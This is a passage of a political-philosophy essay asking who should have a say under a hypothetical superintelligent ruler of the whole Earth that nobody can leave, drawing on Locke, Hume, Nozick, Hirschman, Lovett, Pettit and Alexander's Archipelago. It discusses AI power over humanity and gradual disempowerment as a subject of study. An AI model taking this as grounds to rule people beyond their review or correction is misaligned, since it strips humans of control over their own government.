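All these figures count only people alive now. But Goodin and Arrhenius point out that most laws are timeless, meaning that they apply to whoever comes within their terms until someone amends or repeals them. Some laws apply only to a fixed group, as when the United States authorised payments in 2020 to people who had filed a tax return for 2019. The principle includes fewer people than vote today if a claim to vote requires someone to be subject to the law immediately and with certainty, and far more if it is enough that they will probably be subject to it sooner or later.

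They discuss an American boy of 17 who must register for military service when he turns 18. He will become subject to this duty just by staying alive and in the country. An Australian becomes subject to the laws for Swedish residents only by choosing to move to Sweden. People born under the ruler resemble the boy more than the Australian, but unlike the boy, they could not avoid its rules by living somewhere else.

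Suppose the population stays at 8 billion, everyone lives to 80 and people can vote from 18, so that 100 million people are born each year. If all adults vote on the weapons ban today, then after 31 years half of the living adults will never have voted on it, and after 62 years no living adult will have voted on it. If the ban lasts a thousand years, it will bind another 100 billion people, more than twelve times as many as were alive when it began.

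Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law should expire after 19 years, because by then most of the people alive when it was made would be dead. The equivalent here, counting only adults, would be 31 years. Regular votes would give each generation a say, but even a brief lapse in a weapons ban could be catastrophic. Arrhenius has suggested giving future people "guardian angels" who would vote in their interests. He based this on the all-affected principle, but the all-subjected principle might seem to require something similar. If each of the 100 billion future people had a guardian, the guardians could outvote the living on every question, and the living would hardly be governing themselves.

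A more modest solution is to let people repeal laws passed before they were born. Each law can stay in force while they decide. States treat 17-year-olds in roughly this way, since they will soon be able to vote for candidates who want to repeal laws passed before they could vote.

The all-subjected principle works only if the ruler's rules can change. The ruler's builders might have permanently prevented it from adding prohibitions, which would protect people against domination. If they also made the existing prohibitions impossible to remove, all later generations would live under rules in which they had no say. The builders could instead allow people to repeal prohibitions but not to add any, although they might reasonably hesitate to let a future majority repeal a ban on mass killing.

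### Whether anything should have so wide a domain

So far we have taken the ruler's power for granted and asked who should share in it. Miller thinks this is often the wrong place to begin. Of his three variables, the all-subjected principle determines only the constituency, and only once we have fixed the domain and the scope. Ideally the three would fit together, so that a group of people decided matters that were properly theirs, for the area where they and only they lived. When they don't fit, we can change the domain or the scope instead of adding voters. For example, Miller thinks states should generally stop making criminal laws for the whole world and instead cooperate to control crime across borders.

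This is a better answer for the bay than any of the three readings. Miller observes that even if fishermen should have a voice when someone allocates quotas, the decision could still be local, national or regional. He would settle this partly by asking where people could have equal influence and enough solidarity to accept decisions they dislike. Equal influence requires that people who lose one vote can expect to win others, and 40,000 residents would have little chance of that if the rest of the world regularly voted together for cheap fish. So the ruler should probably have no power over the bay's nets unless they do serious damage elsewhere.

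The weapons ban is different because shrinking its domain would defeat its purpose. If it exempted one island, people could build the weapons there and use them anywhere. Miller does not require every legitimate rule to be democratic, and he allows that states may negotiate valuable international regulations that no electorate could directly control. A treaty might therefore justify the ban. It is less clear that a treaty would justify creating the ruler to enforce the ban. Governments can usually renegotiate or leave a treaty that turns out badly, but with a ruler nobody can resist, they could do so only if its builders had provided for it.

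## What the possibility of leaving does in theories of legitimate rule

People who dislike their government can sometimes leave. They could not leave a ruler of the whole Earth, and many would feel that this alone wronged them, though it is hard to say what the wrong would be. Some philosophers treat a person's decision to stay in a country as a sign that she consents to its government. Others value exit as protection, because people can flee a bad ruler and because a ruler who wants to keep them may treat them better. Others think that someone who could leave depends less on her ruler's will, even if she never does. These ideas often appear together, but they are separate. For example, an open border might save a refugee's life without showing that the neighbours who stayed had consented to their government.

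### Staying as a sign of consent

John Locke gave the best-known version of the argument from consent in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that only a person's own consent could subject him to a government. Because hardly anyone has ever been asked, he argued that people consent tacitly when they own land in a country, lodge there for a week or merely travel on its highways. In effect, being inside the territory counts as consent. Locke did not think this made anyone a member of the society, since foreigners could owe a government obedience all their lives without belonging to it. A landowner who had consented only tacitly could end the obligation by giving up his land, and could then join another commonwealth or found one with others in empty places that nobody owned (*in vacuis locis*).

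Locke also cited the empty places in arguing against the view that everyone is born a permanent subject. If that were true, he argued, there would only ever have been one universal monarchy. History was full of small states because people had left the governments they were born under and set up new ones, which they could do "as long as there was room enough".

If a guest stays at a party after the music gets loud, her host may infer that she doesn't mind it, but only if she could have gone home. No one can leave the territory of a ruler of the whole Earth. If being inside that territory counts as consent, then everyone alive has consented, and nothing anyone could do would count as refusing.

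David Hume thought the argument that staying in a country counts as consent already failed for ordinary states. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he asked whether a poor peasant really has a free choice to leave his country when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He said we might as well claim that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and "must leap into the ocean, and perish" if he leaves. The comparison exaggerates the peasant's position, since some peasants did emigrate, but it fits the superintelligent ruler's subjects almost exactly because they have no way to escape.

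Hume also imagined a usurper whose troops keep such good order for ten or twelve years that nobody rebels or even murmurs. We would not infer that people who secretly hated his treason had consented to his rule. Likewise, the builders of a ruler that nobody can resist could not cite a century of peaceful obedience as evidence that people had accepted it.

Hume nonetheless thought that governments could be legitimate without consent. He pointed out that a prince might sensibly forbid emigration to stop his kingdom from emptying. This would take away his subjects' freedom of choice, but Hume thought it absurd that they would all stop owing him allegiance. He inferred that people owe allegiance because society could not survive without government. If he was right, a ruler that stops everyone from leaving loses no authority by doing so, because the freedom to leave never gave any government its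 authority. Most people today would probably disagree with Hume about the prince, since we tend to think that a state does something seriously wrong when it locks its people in. But we may think this because we want them to be able to escape, not because we think the people who stay in open countries have consented.

A defender of consent could reply that even a very narrow choice can be voluntary, as Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined twenty-six women and twenty-six men who agree on how desirable each member of the opposite sex is. The two at the top marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last woman and the last man must marry each other or stay single. He thought that even this couple marries voluntarily, because the others had a right to choose someone else. In his view, people who narrow my options make my choice nonvoluntary only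 if they had no right to act as they did.

This is about as generous a view of narrow choices as anyone has defended, but it still does not show that the ruler is legitimate. On this view, people would stay under the ruler voluntarily only if the ruler had the right to close off every alternative. But their staying was supposed to show that the ruler had a right to rule them, so the argument would be circular.

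The argument from consent works better for people who choose to enter a country. Hume called a foreigner who settles in a country, knowing its laws beforehand, the truest case of tacit consent. Miller says that visitors consent to a country's laws when they enter it, which helps to explain why tourists have no complaint about lacking a vote. Goodin and Arrhenius draw an analogy with "coming to the nuisance", an idea from the law of neighbours. Someone who buys a house beside a pig farm and then complains about the smell seems to have a weaker case than a neighbour who was there before the pigs.

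The analogy is not very secure even in law. In *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), a London doctor built a consulting room against the wall of a confectioner who had used noisy mortars there for more than twenty years, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. So someone who knowingly enters a situation may still be entitled to object to it. In any case, nobody would move into the ruler's territory the way someone might move next to a pig farm. People would either be alive already when it took power or be born under its rule.

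In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls avoided the problem of exit by treating a political society as closed, so that people enter it only by birth and leave it only by death. He knew that people emigrate, but he denied that a right to do so makes their acceptance of their government voluntary, because leaving a country, unlike leaving a church, often means losing one's language, friends and the culture one grew up in. He concluded that a state must justify its basic laws to its citizens with reasons they could reasonably accept, whether or not they are free to leave.

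Rawls makes the simplifying assumption that society is closed, and critics complain that this leaves his theory with little to offer migrants. Their objection hardly matters under a ruler of the whole Earth, where the assumption would be true. But Rawls's citizens hold political power together as equals, and a ruler's subjects might hold none. At most, then, Rawls shows that rule over people who can't leave is sometimes legitimate.

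### Refuge, pressure and the cost of losing people

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how leaving affects those in charge. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) compared two responses to a firm, an organisation or a state that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Carson's *Exit and Voice* applies the terms to government and counts circumvention, as well as relocation, as a kind of exit. Circumvention is often the only kind available to the poor. Hume's peasant could not emigrate, but he could perhaps hide some grain from the tax collector. A ruler that could enforce its rules everywhere would prevent that too.

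Exit can improve an organisation if the organisation needs the people who are leaving. Hirschman's favourite example of exit failing to do this was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite strong competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to the lorries, so they no longer complained, and the government covered the railway's losses. A superintelligent ruler might need its subjects even less than the railway needed its customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have served their citizens partly because they needed their labour and taxes, and that AI could remove this need. A ruler with machines to do its work could let a billion people leave and lose very little. Those people would have escaped, but their leaving would give the ruler no new reason to treat the others well.

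The railway also suggests an argument that losing exit could be good for people, because the most discontented would have to stay and make trouble. Hirschman noted that Latin American governments had often encouraged their opponents to go into exile, presumably because they expected a quieter life without them. srconstantin (2014) argues in *Exit Voice and Empire* that when one group is hugely dominant, people usually do better to shift it slightly towards their own views than to build a rival from scratch. But people can shift a group only if somebody in it listens to them or fears them. Hirschman came to think that exit and voice could work together after East Germans fled through Hungary in 1989 while others marched in Leipzig. The ruler's subjects could march too, but they would have nowhere to flee, and the ruler would not have to give way to them.

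In his article on borders, Abizadeh reviews arguments for having separate states. One is that dividing power makes tyranny less likely, and many liberals have thought that a world tyranny would be the most terrifying kind. He writes that a local tyranny is less frightening because other states may help to change it from outside and, in the meantime, may take in the people who flee.

Outside pressure on a government can help people who have no way to leave, as long as somewhere lies beyond that government's power. East Germans who could not cross the Wall could still watch West German television, and their government had to worry about what they saw. A haven must also be a place people can reach. Abizadeh adds that other states can't credibly promise a haven if they keep their borders closed. He mentions the *St. Louis*, a ship carrying Jewish refugees from the Nazis, which returned to Europe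 after Cuba and the United States turned it away. Because many people who need a haven today never reach one, people would lose less protection under the ruler than the existence of other states suggests.

The possibility of leaving may still matter a great deal. Immanuel Kant warned in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states. His prediction of collapse depends on the limits of human government, since a king's orders weaken as they pass through many distant officials. A superintelligence that could act everywhere at once might not have this difficulty. Its subjects could then live under the despotism Kant described without the collapse that would have ended it.

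The economist Bryan Caplan worries about this kind of permanence in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He thinks that totalitarian regimes in the twentieth century were vulnerable when a leader died, because the successor might not share his zeal. Freer and richer countries also weakened these regimes by showing rulers and subjects what they were missing. A totalitarian world state would have no such neighbours, and Caplan feared that new technology might also solve the problem of succession, which a superintelligent ruler would not face because it would not need a successor.

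Neither Kant nor Caplan shows that a ruler of the whole Earth would be a tyrant. A person who trusted such a ruler completely could say that she needed no refuge from it and that it would protect her from today's dictators. But she would have to trust it much more than anyone needs to trust a state. Norwegians might still find safety in Sweden if Norway's institutions failed, but everyone would be living under this ruler if it had a flaw that appeared only after fifty years.

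### How much a person would lose by leaving

Being able to leave can matter even to people who never need to. Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, argues that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. He measures dependence by how much they would lose by leaving. A tenant who could rent a similar flat across the street depends very little on her landlord. If there is no other flat in town, she may laugh at his jokes and put up with a broken boiler, even though he has never threatened her.

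Suppose we could score a woman's life, with 0 standing for no life at all, and her life under her present government scores 60. Her cost of exit is 60 minus the score of the best life she could have elsewhere, once the burden of moving is deducted from that second score.

| Where she could go | Life if she stays | Life if she leaves | Cost of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several good countries | 60 | 50 | 10 |
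| One poor country | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Nowhere | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Her daily life is the same in all three cases. But if she can move to good countries, her government can make her life only 10 points worse before she would be better off leaving. If she can move only to one poor country, the government can make her life 40 points worse. If she has nowhere to go, there is no point short of death at which leaving becomes worthwhile.

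The measure gives odd results when we change the ruler's behaviour. If an inescapable ruler cures her illness and raises her score to 90, her cost of exit also rises to 90, so good treatment makes her more dependent by this measure. If the ruler ruins her life and her score falls to 10, her cost of exit is only 10, the same as when she could move to several good countries. It seems perverse to call her less dependent because she has little left to lose.

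In the first row of the table, she can have a life worth 50 whatever her government does. Under an inescapable ruler, all she can count on without the ruler's goodwill is a life worth 0, whether her present life is worth 90 or 10. A kind ruler can improve her present life, but it can raise this minimum only by giving her somewhere to go that it cannot take away again.

Lovett holds that domination requires arbitrary power as well as dependence. A child depends heavily on her parents, but laws and neighbours limit what they may do to her. So people could in principle depend completely on the ruler without being dominated, if something effectively limited its power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) notes that Lovett and other republicans do not count the self-restraint of the powerful as such a limit. Taylor (2016) emphasises that Philip Pettit, the most influential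 of these republicans, gives voice the central role, so on Pettit's theory people might escape domination by controlling the ruler rather than leaving it.

Being free to leave a particular relationship also may not free a person from domination. The nineteenth-century writers whom the political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls labour republicans complained that workers could quit any particular boss but, without land or tools of their own, had to work for some boss. A worker might lose little by leaving her present job. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the problem, she may have no particular dominator yet and still be unable to refuse a relationship in which someone will dominate her. A person who can move freely between communities that all have the same ruler is in a similar position.

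### Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago

Some people have thought that such an arrangement would be close to ideal. In the last part of his book, Nozick argues that no single society could be best for everyone because people differ so much. He proposes a framework in which people may found and join whatever communities they like. One community might hold all property in common, another might organise its life around a religion, and perhaps nobody would choose capitalism. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) argues, for example, that others have no grounds to stop the Amish from living without electricity, as long as the Amish hold no one captive.

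In Nozick's framework, a central authority would prevent communities from invading one another, settle disputes and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick saw that this right would be complicated. A community may have paid to train a surgeon on the understanding that she would work there. A man may want to leave to escape punishment, or may abandon his children by going. Somebody must decide what leavers owe and what they may take with them. Nozick says little about who would control an authority strong enough to do all this, and refers readers to the literature on federations and checks and balances.

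Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a thought experiment in which a wizard reveals a large group of uninhabited islands, and people with similar ideals sail off to found communities there. A united government, UniGov, forbids war between the communities and stops them from damaging one another, for example through carbon emissions. Communities can keep out films and broadcasts they object to. An atheist daughter who wants to leave a conservative Christian island can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free flight to another island. UniGov destroys any city that tries to stop her from leaving.

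In the Archipelago, every ticket that UniGov issues is to another place under UniGov, and even people who sail away to found a new community remain part of the system. Alexander does mention in passing a "barbaric outside world", compared with which the Archipelago's people are proud of being civilised. Without that outside world, the Archipelago is a fairly attractive picture of how a superintelligent ruler might govern the Earth.

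*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a post by the commentator unifixion, describes UniGov's mandate as very narrow because it only has to make sure that every society respects the right of exit. Alexander's own account suggests that this would require a broader mandate. Children may not know that they can leave, so UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every community to tell them about the other communities. It also has to give them a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", which means deciding what counts as brainwashing. To discourage people from educating their children in a high-tax community and then moving to a lower-tax one, it may tax them in their new home.

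People also need somewhere that will let them in. Abizadeh makes the related point that a variety of ways of life among states gives a person more options only if she may join some of them. Most of Alexander's communities can turn away immigrants. Only the capital, which UniGov governs directly, must accept everyone. So a woman whom no other community will admit can always leave her island, but she must then live in the capital under the full government of UniGov, whose rule she can't escape.

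Alexander himself doubts that exit does as much as its admirers hope. Americans can move to another state by driving there and renting a room, but few do so for political reasons, because they have jobs, houses and friends where they are. "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" he asks. His scheme also needs a government that can reach every unhappy child and never abuses its power, a standard that human officials would struggle to meet. A superintelligence might be that capable, but we would still have to assume that it wanted to keep running the Archipelago as Alexander describes.

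### What internal exit can replace

Moving between communities could give people better grounds for accepting local rules than most people have now. An adult who studies the charters of several communities and moves to one resembles Hume's well-informed foreigner, and her consent would be less doubtful than that of nearly any citizen of an existing state. Consent is weaker for people who grow up in a community or see it change around them. As Nozick says, "don't join" is a more forceful reply to a complaint than "leave", because people put down roots. He suggests members could insist on a contract that compensates them if the community changes its character.

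Choosing among places under the same ruler does not amount to consenting to that ruler. The man on Hume's ship might be free to choose among a hundred cabins, and might like the one he picks, without having agreed to sail. Nozick makes a similar point against his own framework when he remarks that friends of liberty never thought America's existence legitimated Czarist Russia. If a real alternative abroad does not justify what a ruler does at home, a choice among places under the same ruler can hardly justify it.

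Internal exit could protect people from one another better than anything we have today. The passengers on the *St. Louis* had to find a government willing to take them, whereas Alexander's atheist daughter only needs to reach an embassy. A village elder who beats his wives would lose them, and a factory town that underpaid its workers might have to raise wages to keep them. Exit would put pressure on small communities, as Hirschman hoped, because they need their members. It would put no pressure on the ruler, which loses nobody when a family moves from one island to the next.

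The same difference appears in the scores. Suppose the woman with a life worth 60 lives in a community under the ruler, and could move to another where her life would be worth 55, allowing for the burden of moving. She would lose only 5 points by leaving, so she hardly depends on her community. But the ruler could lower life in every community to 20 at the same time, and then moving would not help her. She may depend on the ruler more than before, since the ruler now keeps the other communities safe, pays for her flight and stops her neighbours from keeping her there.

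How many rules a person could escape by moving depends on how much the ruler decides. Under a minimal enforcer, someone who hated her community's rules on marriage or work could usually move away from them, but not from the ban on war. A full governor would set the rules on marriage and work itself, and they would be the same wherever she went. A deferring ruler could resemble either, depending on what the human assembly chose to decide for everyone.

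Nozick thought the framework should be permanently voluntary, so that nobody could later turn it into one that forced a way of life on people. A ruler that can't be resisted would have to be designed to keep the framework voluntary. Otherwise it could close the embassies whenever it liked, and the people who had relied on them would have no other government's embassy to go to.

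## Whether losing every exit changes who must be counted

People who lose their last way out of a ruler's power lose a refuge and perhaps some bargaining power. They do not necessarily gain a claim to a say, because they may have had one already. The simplest view is that exit has nothing to do with who belongs in the demos. Someone who disagrees might argue that closing the last exit removes the usual excuses for leaving people out, makes everyone's claim equally strong, or is a further act of coercion that needs its own justification.

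### Subjection with the door open

The no-change argument is the shortest:

1. A person should have a say in a ruler's decisions if and only if she is subject to them.
2. Whether she is subject depends on what the ruler demands of her and what it stands ready to do if she refuses, not on whether she could leave.
3. Therefore, taking away her chance to leave does not change whether she should have a say.

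The situation of ordinary citizens is good evidence for the second premise. A Norwegian who could move to Sweden next month is still subject to Norwegian law this month, and nobody thinks Norway may take away her vote because she could leave.

The premise does fail in an extreme case. Suppose a ruler released people instantly and unconditionally whenever they said a certain word. A thief could say it during his arrest, and the police would have to let him go. The worst this ruler could do to anyone would be to make them leave, so it would be more like a chess club than a state. But no government offers an exit like that. Norway lets people emigrate, but its police will stop a suspected thief at the airport, and a ruler that prohibits mass killing would hardly release a man who had just poisoned a reservoir. People are subject to any ruler that can catch them before they leave. If that ruler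 then stops letting people leave, its subjects are the same people as before.

A more serious doubt comes from the view that domination gives people a claim to a say. Lovett measures people's dependence partly by what they would lose by leaving, so closing the exit could turn mild domination into severe domination. On that view, the second premise is false for anyone whose claim was too weak to count before the exit closed. This matters little if the ruler already governs most of people's lives, but it may matter a great deal if the ruler enforces only two or three bans.

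### The Wall and the worldwide ruler

On Saturday 12 August 1961, a nurse in East Berlin could still reach the West by city train. Leaving without permission was already a crime, but roughly three million people had left since East Germany was founded in 1949. That night the government began closing the border with troops and barbed wire, and soon built the Wall. For most of the next 28 years, border guards shot at people who tried to cross.

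Building the Wall seriously wronged the nurse, but it is hard to believe that it also gave her a claim to a say in how East Germany ran its hospitals and schools. The government was making those decisions for her while the trains were still running, so she already had that claim on the Saturday. She could also already vote in elections, though only on a single list of candidates, and the Wall didn't change who could vote or how little the votes were worth.

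Most East German citizens could not leave, but there were still places beyond the state's rule. The table varies separately whether people can leave and whether any place lies beyond the ruler's control, and lists who has a claim to a say in each case.

| | People may leave | Nobody may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Some people live beyond its power | An ordinary state: residents, on its laws; foreigners too, on its border law, if Abizadeh is right | East Germany, 1961 to 1989: the same people, with residents also having a claim to a say in the ban on leaving |
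| Nobody lives beyond its power | A worldwide ruler that releases anyone who asks: everyone, on its rules and on the terms of release | A worldwide ruler that releases nobody: everyone, on its rules and on the ban on leaving |

The lack of an outside makes the demos universal, since moving down either column adds billions of people to it. Moving across a row subjects the same people to a harsh new rule, which they can demand a say in, but adds nobody.

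Even if a ruler releases anyone who asks, its subjects have a claim to a say in whether the exit stays open, including those who never mean to use it. Abizadeh makes a similar argument about borders in a note. A reader had suggested that a state does not compromise foreigners' autonomy merely by having the right to close its border, so long as it leaves the border open. Abizadeh replies that democrats cannot be content with a limit that holds only "thanks to the goodness of citizens' hearts". That objection applies equally to a ruler that lets people leave out of kindness.

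### Transients, trapped guests and expatriates

The no-change argument assumes that every subject should have a say, but most versions of the all-subjected principle make exceptions. The fewer-excuses argument is about what happens to them:

1. A ruler may leave a subject out of the demos only for a good reason.
2. The usual reason for leaving out tourists and other transients is that they will soon go back to a country that counts them.
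3. If nobody can leave, this reason applies to nobody.
4. Therefore, a ruler that nobody can leave may not exclude anyone as a transient.

The second premise fits what theorists say. Dahl's 1989 test left out people passing through, and elsewhere Dahl described the adults who must have political rights as those "permanently residing in the country and subject to its laws". Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, similarly treats legitimacy as a question about a state's power over its more or less permanent residents. In a sense, he says, a state does not impose its monopoly of power on resident foreigners, because they are formally free to leave if they are citizens of another state. Abizadeh leaves open what rights tourists should have.

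Suppose a Danish engineer arrives in a small country for two weeks' work, and the government permanently closes the border while she is there. Nobody would have thought she should vote in her first week. Ten years later she still lives under the country's laws and pays its taxes, and she will until she dies. She agreed, at most, to obey those laws for two weeks, and her vote in Denmark gives her no control over the government she lives under. The reason for excluding her no longer applies, so losing her exit has changed who must be counted.

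Her claim does not depend on who closed the exit. If a landslide had permanently blocked the only way out, she would live under the same government for just as long.

The engineer is a good counterexample to the no-change argument, but the ruler would have few subjects like her. A Korean student spending a year in Vancouver is a transient in Canada, but she wouldn't be one under a ruler that governs both countries, since she would be its subject before, during and after her trip. This would be true even if the ruler released anyone who asked, because only people from outside its territory can pass through it. The conclusion of the fewer-excuses argument is therefore right for a worldwide ruler, but the excuse of transience disappears because nowhere is outside the ruler's territory, whether or not people can exit its rule. Canada could still leave the student out of its own elections, since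 she can go back to Seoul.

Most other exclusions do not depend on whether people can leave. Beckman lists the citizens whom democracies often keep from voting: children, prisoners, people with mental disabilities and people living abroad. Losing the exit does not make a six-year-old better able to judge a law, and a court takes away a burglar's vote to punish him. If these exclusions are wrong, they were already wrong when people could leave.

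Citizens living abroad are different, because their exclusion depends on their having left. López-Guerra (2005), in *Should Expatriates Vote?*, argues that letting them keep their votes is essentially incompatible with democratic ideals. Burton (2026) reports that democratic theorists tend to reject the practice, partly because people abroad are not sufficiently subject to the laws. Constitutional courts, however, have overwhelmingly upheld these citizens' right to vote in national elections, and Burton herself defends the practice.

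A ruler of the whole Earth has no expatriates until it lets someone leave. If López-Guerra is right, those who leave should then lose their say in the rules they no longer live under. But they might keep a say in whether they may return. If the ruler would use force to keep them out, they are in the same position as foreigners at a border, who Abizadeh argues have a claim to take part in deciding the rules of entry.

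### Subjection for life

Even if everybody counts, they might not all count equally. The equal-depth argument is an attempt to show that they should:

1. Thresholds for inclusion and unequal shares of say are justified only if some people are more deeply subject to the ruler than others.
2. Under a ruler that nobody can leave, everyone is subject for life.
3. So everyone is equally deeply subject.
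4. Therefore, thresholds and unequal shares are unjustified.

The argument works against one kind of threshold, the waiting period. A state that makes newcomers wait five years before they can vote does so because some of them may not stay. Under an inescapable ruler everyone stays, so there is no reason to wait to see who will.

But "equally deeply" does not follow from "for life". When the ruler takes power, a man of 85 may have five years left under it and a newborn girl may have eighty. Even people of the same age can bear very different burdens. A rule that opens every virology laboratory to inspection may govern a virologist's whole working day, while a shepherd never notices it. The gap would probably be narrower under a full governor, but a detailed code that treats everybody alike on paper can still forbid one person's religion and permit another's.

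Abizadeh's reason for unequal shares also still applies. He would give foreigners more say over a border the more they need to cross it. By the same reasoning, people would have more say over a closed exit the more they need to leave. A small sect whose members believe that no machine should watch them might have one of the largest shares. So people's shares might differ most in the decision to close the exit, even though closing it was supposed to make everyone equal. Abizadeh adds that nobody can legitimately decide which options are valuable to whom without hearing from the people concerned.

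It would be just as wrong to give people larger shares the more deeply they are subjected. A prisoner lives under the same criminal law as the judge who sentenced him, and also under prison rules about when he may eat, wash and see his children. Few people would give him three votes to her one. Equal votes may be right under an inescapable ruler, but they need some other defence, such as the idea that people are equals however much the law controls their lives.

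### The ban on leaving

The further-wrong argument does not try to add people to the demos or to equalise their shares. It treats the closing of the exit as one more coercive act:

1. Whoever exercises coercive power owes a democratic justification to everyone subject to it.
2. Forbidding people to leave, and standing ready to stop them by force, subjects them to coercion.
3. The ruler does this to everyone.
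4. Therefore, the ruler owes everyone a democratic justification for closing the exit, as well as for its other rules.

Abizadeh draws his conclusion only about barring people from entering, but his reasoning better fits barring them from leaving. The contented slave and contented prisoner in his examples are both forbidden to leave. James doubted that a border law applies to a Zambian who has not set out for the border, but that doubt does not arise for people already in the ruler's power.

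A ban on leaving makes all the ruler's other rules inescapable, so it needs a stronger justification than, say, a ban on fireworks. It would therefore be a weak reply for Miller to say that the ruler prevents people from doing only one thing and leaves them everything else on Earth.

Counting a ban on leaving as subjection usually adds no one to the demos, because people forbidden to leave are normally subject to the ruler's other rules too. It would add people only if the ruler had no other rules, because then the ban alone would make everyone its subject.

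The third premise is not true of every inescapable ruler. Suppose people who dislike the ruler can sail to one last free island, and the ruler then extends its laws there. People may still sail to the island, but doing so no longer frees them from the ruler. The islanders can demand a justification for their new laws, but nobody is banned from leaving. The further-wrong argument therefore applies only to a ruler that would use force on people who tried to leave.

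### Exits closed by nature

If the ruler governed the whole Earth, people could leave its territory only by going into space, where they cannot breathe. The ruler could argue, with some justification, that it did not create this barrier.

In *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth*, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell (2015) considers freedom in places that nobody can safely leave. He holds that the lack of air, water and food in space is a fact of nature, like our inability to fly without machines, rather than a denial of liberty. But it forces settlers to depend on one another, which gives power to whoever runs the equipment. In his earlier *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty*, he warns that Earth's traditional buffers against tyranny are weaker or missing in space, and that settlers may need so many laws to protect their freedom that the laws themselves become a form of despotism.

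Cockell does not think this outcome is inevitable. He recommends assuming that tyranny will emerge and building in checks beforehand (Cockell, 2022). In the Space Settlement Progress interview *Freedom Engineering in Space*, he suggests multiplying the sources of oxygen so that nobody can monopolise it. The engineer Robert Zubrin, who wants people to settle Mars, thinks Cockell exaggerates the danger, according to the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2024).

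In a Martian colony of 500 people where one company makes the air, a colonist cannot walk away from the company's rules, because she would suffocate. Nobody created that barrier, but if the company also locks up the only ship to Earth, it has closed an exit itself. In either case she has a claim to a say in the rules, because she is subject to them for as long as she lives there. She has the complaint in the further-wrong argument only if the company locks up the ship.

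Rulers have a motive to blur this difference. In Cockell's volume, the novelist Stephen Baxter discusses "The Cold Equations", a 1954 story by Tom Godwin. A girl stows away on a small ship carrying medicine to a colony. The ship has too little fuel for her weight, and regulations require the pilot to put her out of the airlock. Godwin presents this as the unavoidable result of physical laws. Baxter objects that people designed a ship with no margin and guarded it with only a "Do Not Enter" sign. He thinks that anyone who overlooks this invites a charge of authoritarianism, and he sums up the bad argument as "Because there is vacuum beyond that bulkhead, you must do as I say". A ruler that controlled every rocket factory could make the same argument to everyone on Earth.

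Existing states also confine people, even without walls, because they cover nearly all the habitable land and someone whose own state lets her leave may find that no other will admit her. Pettit nevertheless denies that a state dominates people merely by continuing to exist, a view he also defended in *On the People's Terms* (2012). He argues that a state has no acceptable alternative to keeping its power, because other states would take over its land and people if it gave that power up. On his view, its continued existence is therefore not voluntary and does not impose its will on anyone. He also sees little practical point in asking whether there ought to be a system of states, since "there is no agent to which we can address a suitable prescription".

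*Domination and Enforcement* argues, against Pettit, that a stateless world would be best for individual freedom, if only we could reach it. So even where a state is justified in enforcing its laws, that is "an unfortunate fact".

Pettit's defence of states does not apply to the ruler, because the ruler has no rivals waiting to seize its territory and is an agent that people could make demands of. The ruler might answer that wars would return if it stood down, so it has no acceptable alternative either. Even if true, this would excuse the ruler for staying in power but not for refusing to let any particular person leave, since it could let a thousand people go and still keep the peace among everyone else.

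The best reason for refusing to let people leave is that a thousand people beyond the ruler's reach might be able to create a plague that killed everybody else. That reason might be decisive. But the ruler would then be choosing to keep people in because of what they might do, and they could fairly demand a say in whether the danger was great enough to justify it.

### Reserves, referendums and starships

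A ruler might try to create a place outside its rule without giving up any power. Suppose it exempts a large island from all its rules but patrols the sea and would sink any ship that brought weapons in or out. The islanders are still subject to that one prohibition, so they have a claim to a say in it.

The case is harder if the ruler demands nothing of the islanders and merely keeps other people away. It does not threaten them or stand ready to use force on them, so on Abizadeh's account they may not be its subjects. But it could end the exemption whenever it liked. Pettit describes a similar case from 1766, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax that the American colonists hated, but also passed the Declaratory Act, which asserted its full power to make laws that bound them. The colonists were enraged because Parliament still claimed to be their master. The islanders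 are in much the same position, except that they could not fight a war of independence. They are not really outside the ruler's power, and they should at least have a say in whether the exemption continues.

Another difficult case is a ruler that people chose. Suppose 70% of the world's adults vote to install one and to make the decision irrevocable. Pettit's discussion of slave contracts suggests that those who voted yes still have a claim to be counted. In ancient Rome, a foreigner might more or less voluntarily become a slave to live in the city, but his consent did not prevent his master from dominating him afterwards. Likewise, people who voted for the ruler are still subject to it. They may have less reason than the other 30% to complain that there is no exit, but both groups belong in the demos.

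People born after the ruler is set up never had a choice about it. Pettit briefly considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and that people have designed to do everything citizens might wish. He dismisses it partly because no robot could keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests changed, though a superintelligence probably could. His other objection applies however capable the robot is. Unless people can review the arrangement and decide whether to keep it, later generations will be subject to the will of those who set it up, who will eventually be dead and unable to justify anything to anyone. The living would still have a claim to a say, but perhaps only the ruler could give them one.

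The last case is a group of settlers who want to leave for another star. Until they go, they are subjects like everyone else. After they leave, their status depends on whether the ruler can and would follow them. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) argue in *Outrunning the law* that a group fleeing stronger pursuers might escape by leaving at a significant fraction of the speed of light.

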